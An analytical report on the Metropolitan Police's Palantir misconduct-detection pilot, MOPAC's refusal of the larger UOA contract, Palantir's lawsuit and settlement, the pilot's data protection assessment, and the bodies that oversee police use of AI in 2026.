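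Jukes thought that was unfair. He wrote that the Met had formally submitted its approach and engaged with MOPAC for two months, and that the disagreement was about the scheme of delegation, not a breach of the law. His timeline is good evidence of engagement, but it does not show that MOPAC approved the strategy before the Met acted on it. The Met selected a supplier before MOPAC's investment meeting considered the business case.

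MOPAC could also have intervened sooner. At a hearing on 17 June, London Assembly members asked why nobody had stopped the process earlier if using a single supplier was unacceptable, according to the AI-generated summary by Open Council Network. Jukes sensibly proposed making MOPAC's representatives on the executive committee responsible for objecting at the time to any decision they thought broke the rules.

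### One supplier

Comer-Schwartz also wrote that the Met had not provided "a reasonable process of competition or market testing". The Met had again used a government framework, this time BOS 2. Jukes said the force had considered four routes, from awarding the contract without approaching the market to running a full open competition. It chose a desk-based assessment of the services listed on the framework, which found "only one viable service offering". He added that the framework's suppliers had already competed openly to join it, and that the Met had taken legal advice throughout.

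Comer-Schwartz told the Assembly that she objected to how the Met had used the framework, not to the framework itself. Such a purchase can comply with procurement law and still leave the buyer unsure whether another company would have done the work for less.

The result of a desk-based assessment also depends on what the buyer asks for. Jukes wrote that the pilot's speed was why the Met had been "ambitious in designing the requirements for UOA". If the force based those requirements on what Palantir had just shown it, Palantir had an advantage before the assessment began. This does not prove that the Met wrote the specification for one company. Jukes also attributed the lack of rivals to how few suppliers could yet offer engineers and secure data centres in the UK. He said the contract's one-year terms would let the Met test the market again as that changed.

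### Value for money

The Met projected savings of £75.5 million over two years. Comparing Jukes's figures with the contract price shows when the benefit was expected.

| | First year | Optional second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract price | £25.3m | £24.8m | £50.1m |
| Projected savings | £27.3m | £48.2m | £75.5m |
| Net saving | £2.0m | £23.4m | £25.4m |

More than 90 per cent of the net saving depended on the second year. If the first year's savings had been 8 per cent lower than projected, the Met would have lost money that year. Alliance News reported that MOPAC was not satisfied that the Met could pay for both years without "unacceptable" effects on other budgets. Comer-Schwartz also noted that the price had risen to the top of the original range after the Met negotiated with Palantir. Jukes replied that the contract was affordable "with some prioritisation of spend".

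The refusal also disrupted the Met's plan to balance its budget by removing 1,150 posts. UOA was supposed to cover the work of 500 of them, including 100 in serious and organised crime. Rowley conceded that the force had no developed list of alternatives, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Palantir moves to sue Mayor of London over blocked Met AI contract*. He later warned of up to 750 job cuts. When the Assembly's police committee questioned Comer-Schwartz in June, she had not seen the options for cuts, but she said "I make no apologies" for overseeing large sums of public money, according to *Deputy mayor questioned over blocked Palantir deal*.

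Jukes argued that MOPAC had agreed a budget that relied on new technology to avoid such cuts. His complaint is fair if MOPAC expected the savings without allowing the Met to buy anything quickly. But the budget passages he quoted mention technology and AI in general, not this contract. The Met had made more than two-fifths of its planned post reductions depend on a purchase MOPAC had not approved.

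### Data protection was not among the published grounds

The published grounds for refusal were about procurement and cost. None concerned data protection, although MOPAC had received the pilot's DPIA more than three weeks earlier. Jukes wrote that senior Met staff had spent a lot of time answering MOPAC's questions about data protection, access and control. Because the letter did not mention these subjects, he wrote, "we presume" MOPAC was reassured.

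This was a weak inference, because MOPAC already had enough reasons to refuse and did not need to reach a view on data protection. Comer-Schwartz's reported remarks do not settle the matter. On 20 May, the day before the refusal, she and Jukes described the pilot's safeguards to the Assembly's police committee, including conditions under data protection law and the ethics panel's involvement, according to Open Council Network. This suggests that she was prepared to defend the pilot at least in part. At the June hearing she explained the refusal by procedure and value for money. The summaries of the two hearings do not mention her saying that the DPIA had satisfied MOPAC, but they are short and could have left it out.

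MOPAC probably had access to the DPO's concerns. Jukes described the copy MOPAC received as the "current" DPIA, and the DPO had given the advice four weeks earlier, so the copy should have included it unless the Met had redacted it. However, the Met had already chosen its supplier for UOA when MOPAC received the copy.

The pilot's DPIA was also of limited use for judging UOA, because it covered a search for misconduct among the Met's own staff. Combining intelligence reports with the contents of seized phones would create different risks for suspects, victims and witnesses. Jukes's timeline lists no DPIA for UOA itself. This was not necessarily a breach, because no processing had begun. But if the Met had waited to do one until after signing the contract, it would have assessed the risks too late to change its choice of product, as it did in the pilot.

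MOPAC refused the contract on procurement grounds, so its decision did not settle whether the pilot was lawful or whether UOA would have been. A new competition could correct the fault MOPAC had identified and still produce a system with the same data protection problems. In July, Susan Hall, the Conservative chair of the police committee, wrote to Comer-Schwartz about the consequences of the refusal and asked, among other things, how far MOPAC and the Met had considered the risk of a legal challenge to UOA's work (Hall, 2026).

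### Palantir's claim

Palantir's lawsuit centred on a remark made before the refusal. In late April, a spokesperson for the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, expressed concern about spending public money on "firms who act contrary to London's values" (Midlane, 2026, *Sadiq Khan Moves to Block Met Police Deal With Palantir*). Critics of Palantir object to its work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement.

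MOPAC said that such concerns could not legally influence its decision. Alliance News reported that, on the day of the refusal, Khan was expecting to ask the government whether buyers should be able to consider a company's ethics. That fits MOPAC's position, since he would have had less reason to ask if he thought the rules already allowed it. But it also shows that he cared about the issue, and Palantir could reasonably ask whether his concern had affected the decision.

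Palantir filed its claim in June, alleging that MOPAC had introduced an "unlawful veto" based on its values and ethics. It asked the High Court to quash the refusal and order that Palantir receive the contract. At a hearing on 9 July, the judge set the trial for January 2027 and rejected Palantir's request for an earlier date, according to Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’* (2026).

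In June, Comer-Schwartz reportedly told the Assembly that her decision was not about legal compliance. The Jewish Chronicle's *Sadiq Khan’s texts and emails to be searched* (2026) reports that MOPAC's lawyers went further at a hearing in September. They argued that the Met's procurement strategy was unlawful or carried "an unacceptable risk of unlawfulness", so refusal was the only realistic decision. This argument would have helped MOPAC in court, because its opinion of Palantir could have made no difference if it had to refuse the contract anyway.

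By then MOPAC had agreed to search the messages of Khan and more than a dozen officials for relevant material. It had also confirmed that Khan's former communications director had "initiated" press briefings about the refusal. A trial might have shown what officials said privately about Palantir's values while MOPAC considered the contract.

### The October settlement

The two sides settled on 14 October and withdrew their allegations. In a joint statement, MOPAC said its decision "was not based on Palantir's values or ethics". It acknowledged that reporting of the spokesperson's remark "could have incorrectly created the impression" that values had been a factor. It also said it had never had a policy against contracting with Palantir, which was "free and welcomed to participate" in the new procurement.

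Prinsley (2026), in *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’*, presents this as an admission that Khan's office had created a false impression, though the words "could have" make it a more limited concession. Koopman (2026), in *Khan climbdown*, reports that Palantir had also wanted to protect itself against discrimination in future contracts and repair any damage to its reputation. The statement helped with both, but MOPAC's refusal stood and Palantir did not get the contract it had asked the court to award. No judge decided whether values had influenced the refusal or whether the Met's procurement was lawful.

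Prinsley writes that the case is "understood to have cost the taxpayer up to £3.3m", but does not name a source or break down the figure. That maximum would be nearly seven times the original price of the pilot.

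## The assessment is published and the pilot continues, June to December 2026

Computer Weekly received the DPIA on 3 June 2026 and published its examination on 26 June. In between, it sent the Met two sets of questions. The force answered the first with a general statement that the pilot let it "act more fairly and consistently" and deal with problems before they escalated. It refused to answer the second, saying it was "not going to provide this level of detail".

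On the day the article appeared, Police Professional reported that MOPAC had allowed the pilot to run for another 12 months. Most of the people whose data was in the system therefore could not read about the assessment until after MOPAC had made that decision.

### The questions the Met refused to answer

The second set of questions covered five subjects. Partial answers to some of them appear elsewhere, mainly in Jukes's letter to MOPAC of 12 June.

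| Subject | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| No competitive tender for the pilot | Jukes cited failed earlier attempts, slow progress on the EDP and recommendations from other public bodies |
| Sharing data that was "not essential" | The Met has given no reasons for individual categories of data |
| Unfinished security controls | Jukes referred to "appropriate controls" but gave no completion dates |
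| Exposure to US jurisdiction | No answer |
| Disposal of the data after the pilot | No answer from the Met, although the standard terms of the original framework require Palantir to destroy its copies |

The Met had no duty to answer a trade publication, and a detailed account of its security could help a thief. But it would have revealed little by confirming that access logging now worked or that Palantir would have to delete the records.

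The question about jurisdiction arises because the Met's supplier, Palantir's British subsidiary, has an American parent company. The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets American authorities with a warrant require certain technology companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Suppose US prosecutors suspected a Met officer of helping a criminal in New York. They could ask the British authorities for the officer's duty records or try to serve a warrant on Palantir in the United States. Keeping the records on a server in London would not by itself block the warrant. Palantir could contest it, for example by arguing that the parent company did not control data its subsidiary held for a customer.

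Such a demand is unlikely for most of the workforce, because an American prosecutor would rarely need a London constable's sickness record. The risk is more serious for officers in counter-terrorism or diplomatic protection, whose shifts and movements could interest a foreign government. A careful assessment would cover where Palantir stores the data, who holds the encryption keys, and whether the company must tell the Met about a foreign demand and challenge it.

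The Met declined to say whether it had evaluated this risk, and no answer from Palantir about the pilot is on record. When Jukes defended the larger contract, he said that few suppliers could offer engineers and secure data centres in the UK, so the force evidently cared where its data was. British data centres make it easier to control physical access to the servers, but an American parent company is still subject to American law.

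### Another year without a competition

MOPAC's spokesperson told Police Professional that the Deputy Mayor had ordered a new competition for the long-term contract, "open to a wide range of potential suppliers". The extension would let the force keep using the pilot in the meantime. Assistant Commissioner Rachel Williams said the work had already led to cases that the Directorate of Professional Standards was pursuing.

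*Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract* (Sheera, 2026) presents this as a reversal by the Mayor, which is only partly fair. MOPAC had refused a £50 million system for criminal intelligence, while the extension continued an existing project and cost about a twenty-fifth as much.

The criticism is stronger on competition. In May MOPAC had faulted the Met for failing to test the market. According to the notice on Stotles, the new contract, worth £1,959,996, was a direct award to Palantir under Back Office Software 2, the government framework the Met had also used for the refused contract. Mercell lists MOPAC as the buyer, so it is formally the purchaser as well as the overseer. Mercell dates the notice to 20 July and classes it as a "voluntary ex ante transparency" notice. Buyers publish these to announce a direct award and reduce the risk that a competitor later has the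 contract cancelled.

There was a practical case for a direct award, because a competition could have taken much of the year that the stopgap contract was meant to cover. Switching the system off might also have harmed officers already under investigation, who may need the original calculations to dispute a flag.

The drawback is that Palantir gains a longer lead over its competitors. By the summer of 2027 it will have worked with the Met's data for about a year and a half, and the force's staff will know Palantir's dashboards. The Met could reduce this advantage by giving every bidder the same disguised records to work on, and by basing its requirements on the misconduct it wants to find instead of the features Foundry already has.

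It is also unclear what arrangement covered the pilot before the new contract. The last known extension ended on 15 May, six weeks before the reports of MOPAC's approval.

The notice describes the purpose in general terms, referring to the Met's budget deficit, the need to "modernise policing" and a piloted capability "to drive improvements in our current operating environment". It doesn't mention misconduct. Williams said the force was also exploring wider uses of the technology to streamline administration.

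If those uses involve the same personal data, the Met will need to assess them separately. Using absence records to decide which teams should lose posts, for example, would serve a different purpose from looking for fraud and pose different risks to people who are often ill. Keeping the data for another year is also a reason to review the existing assessment.

By early December, none of three documents had become public: an updated DPIA, the explanatory document for staff that the DPO recommended in March, and an entry for the pilot under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Met may have revised the assessment without publishing it, and may have told staff more internally. The transparency record would probably be the most useful of the three to outsiders, because its template covers how a tool works, what data it uses and how people review its results.

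The promised competition was also slow to appear. In June Jukes welcomed Comer-Schwartz's commitment to "re-procure UOA at pace" and hoped the process would take three months. When MOPAC settled Palantir's lawsuit in October, it was still inviting the company to take part. No tender notice or winning bidder was on record by early December. If the competition is still unfinished in summer 2027, MOPAC will again have to choose between extending the pilot and letting it end.

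Other forces' experience of Palantir is mixed, although Jukes had cited their recommendations. *Revealed* (Amin, 2026) reports that 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had been using the company's technology. Five of them, all in the East Midlands, are leaving a Palantir data pilot because the regional unit that ran it decided not to take it forward. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools under development with Palantir that would let investigators analyse mobile phone data with AI. These projects are too different from the Met's search for misconduct to show how it will turn out, but the East Midlands decision shows that police can try Palantir's software and then stop.

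### Who could check the assessment

The Home Office does not review forces' DPIAs. Jones told Parliament in a second answer on 11 June that it does not monitor whether forces carry out ethical reviews either. It had issued no guidance on the Met's "governance, retention or oversight arrangements" for the trial. The minister said this was because police forces are operationally independent.

That principle stops ministers from deciding whom the police investigate, so it is a good reason to keep them away from individual flags, but a weaker one for the department to ignore how long a force keeps health data on its whole workforce. The Home Office supported the National Police Chiefs' Council in producing guidance for forces on buying data integration tools, including their impact on data protection, but did not check how the Met handled this project.

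MOPAC was in a better position to act. It had held a redacted copy of the DPIA since April, and the Met needed its approval for the new contract. Jaffer's *Oversight of AI use in policing must keep up with deployment* quotes Khan as saying MOPAC's role includes assuring Londoners that AI tools "and the data they use are managed appropriately". MOPAC could have approved the extension on condition that the Met finished its access logging and told staff what data it was using. Its public statements mention only the new procurement, though it may have set other conditions privately.

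The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory group, had some involvement in the spring, but there is no record of its opinion on the pilot. Outsiders cannot tell whether its members read the DPIA or had objections. The panel has published views on police technology before, including a 2019 report on live facial recognition.

The London Assembly questioned the people responsible but published no examination of the DPIA. Its police committee heard from Jukes in May and from Comer-Schwartz in June, when the main subject was the blocked contract. In September the full Assembly voted 11 to 8 for a motion on public procurement, published in London Assembly's *After Palantir, Assembly calls for greater investment in British businesses* (2026). Members asked the Mayor to support British alternatives to large overseas suppliers and called for a review of whether major technology contracts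 across City Hall's organisations give enough weight to ethics, transparency and competition. The motion mentions the blocked contract and Palantir's lawsuit, but not the pilot, which Palantir was still running for the Met.

The motion could affect who wins the next contract. It would do less to address officers' concerns about their sickness records, because a British supplier could hold just as much data with the same gaps in its controls.

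The ICO has the strongest powers, because it can demand information and order a force to stop processing data. There is no public record that it investigated the pilot, advised on it or received a request for prior consultation. The ICO may work on a case for a long time before announcing anything, so the lack of a record does not mean that it approved the pilot. It acted in October 2026 in a case about another platform, over conduct that had ended two years earlier.

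Campaigners want more checks before a system goes live. At a City Hall summit in July, Ruth Ehrlich of Liberty said there was "no overarching framework" for how police use technology, and called for an independent regulator. Data protection and human rights law already apply to the pilot, so the gap is narrower than that phrase may suggest. But those laws mostly rely on a force to assess its own project first, and outsiders tend to get involved after something has gone wrong.

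At the same summit, Jaffer reports, Marion Oswald of Northumbria University described how remote weapons detection could turn stop and search into "search and stop". Officers traditionally need reasonable suspicion before searching someone, but the technology scans people before there is any suspicion. The pilot makes a similar change to misconduct investigations, because it searches everyone's records to see who stands out rather than waiting for a complaint. Rowley has praised it for reducing the force's reliance on complaints from colleagues and the public.

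### The Auror reprimand and the Met's other data failures

The ICO did take formal action against the Met in August and October 2026, over matters unconnected with Palantir. In August it issued a reprimand (a formal criticism) and an enforcement notice (a binding order). Police Professional's *ICO orders MPS to improve data protection after serious disclosure breaches* (2026) reports that the case concerned two unlawful disclosures. In one, an officer served unredacted documents that gave an alleged stalker the victim's new address and telephone number, along with three witnesses' details.

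The regulator blamed wider weaknesses in training, governance and compliance. Weeks later, most of the Met's officers had still not completed data protection training that the force described as mandatory, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Most Met Police officers yet to complete 'mandatory' training on data protection* (2026). For the pilot, the DPO had recommended training for the staff who used Foundry. They may have completed the mandatory training, but the Met could not assume that its workforce knew the basic rules.

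The October case concerned Auror, a platform on which retailers share reports and CCTV images of shoplifting. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Met officers and staff used it between March 2023 and September 2024 without the force's formal approval. They created about 500 accounts, of which 375 were active. From January 2024 they uploaded personal information about 179 people, including three under 18. In one incident, an officer added the full names of suspects recognised in a shop's CCTV images.

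The ICO found that the Met had:

- processed personal information unlawfully, without consent and where sharing it was not necessary for law enforcement;
- failed to protect the information properly or follow its own approval process for outside technology;
- failed to complete a DPIA before high-risk processing;
- continued to lack adequate measures to ensure that staff used only approved outside technology.

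Retailers encouraged officers to join Auror to get CCTV footage, and police accounts were free, according to *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026). The Met said its officers had acted in good faith. It later suspended Auror, then reintroduced it in January 2026 with an assessment and a contract. The ICO still issued another reprimand and enforcement notice because the force had not shown that it could stop the same thing happening with a different product.

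The Auror case is not evidence that the Palantir pilot was unlawful. The Met handled the adoption of Palantir better, because senior managers chose it, signed a contract and completed a DPIA before live data arrived, whereas individual officers adopted Auror without approval.

The case is more useful as evidence of how well the force's controls worked. The Met had relied on what Heaton, citing The Register, calls "soft controls", such as staff training and reminders about policy. The ICO thought people often overlooked these and that the force needed technical measures too. It also criticised the Met for not testing whether its controls worked. Officers used Auror for 18 months, and two internal incident reports eventually brought the problem to light.

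The same reasoning applies to Foundry. The Met had recorded in the DPIA that two technical controls, automated access limits and logs, were unfinished. Until it completed them, it was relying mainly on soft controls, such as a policy telling investigators to open only the records they need.

According to Heaton, the ICO learned about Auror when the Met's data protection officer mentioned it in a conversation about something else. The officer is the force's point of contact with the regulator and could have raised the Palantir pilot in the same way, but it is not known whether that happened.

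### The December hearing

The Assembly's police committee returned to the pilot on 2 December, as part of a much broader hearing on how the Met uses AI in frontline policing (London Assembly, *The future of policing with AI*, 2026). Palantir's Louis Mosley told members that the pilot was still under way and focused on "integrity problems within the Met".

Anna Cardoso of Liberty said that freedom of information requests and similar methods were not revealing enough about how police use AI. Her point is supported by Computer Weekly's experience, since it obtained the DPIA but could not get the Met to explain the gaps in it. Cardoso also described trust in police AI as "downstream from public trust in policing themselves", so publishing more about the software would probably not be enough on its own to build that trust.

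Jaffer reports that Cardoso gave examples of misuse elsewhere. Dorset Police suspended an officer accused of using AI to generate evidence and case documents that would secure the results he wanted. The chief of West Midlands Police apologised to MPs for incorrect evidence about a ban on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The evidence included an example invented by Microsoft's Copilot. These cases are good reasons to check AI output before relying on it, but both involved software that writes text, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of a system that compares rosters with building-entry records. They are much more relevant if the Met uses a language model to summarise an officer's file.

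Polling results varied with the question asked. In the Police Foundation's research, published in June, more Londoners opposed police use of AI in general than supported it, yet about eight in ten supported the police "adopting new forms of technology". Confidence in the police's current ability to use technology was generally low. These views are compatible, because someone can want the police to have better tools while doubting that they will use AI well.

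Much of the questioning of Mosley was about a 22-point manifesto in which Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote that some cultures "remain dysfunctional and regressive". Benali Hamdache, a Green member of the Assembly who had proposed the September motion, worried that such views might shape the company's tools. Mosley replied that the manifesto had no "material bearing on the way that we've designed the software" and represented the views of an individual, not the corporation. Hamdache said afterwards that Palantir should disown the manifesto.

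Karp's published opinions are weak evidence of bias in the pilot. Hamdache was right that they can damage trust, since it is hard to separate a company entirely from its chief executive's views. But as controller, the Met is responsible for which records the system compares and what the force does with the flags. Whatever Karp believes, a system could treat disabled officers unfairly because of how it counts absences.

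The Met could address that concern by publishing the results of the fairness tests that Jukes described to the same committee in May. Figures on how often the system flags officers of different ethnic groups, or officers with disabilities, and how often investigators then clear them, would give the Assembly better evidence than the manifesto for judging the software.
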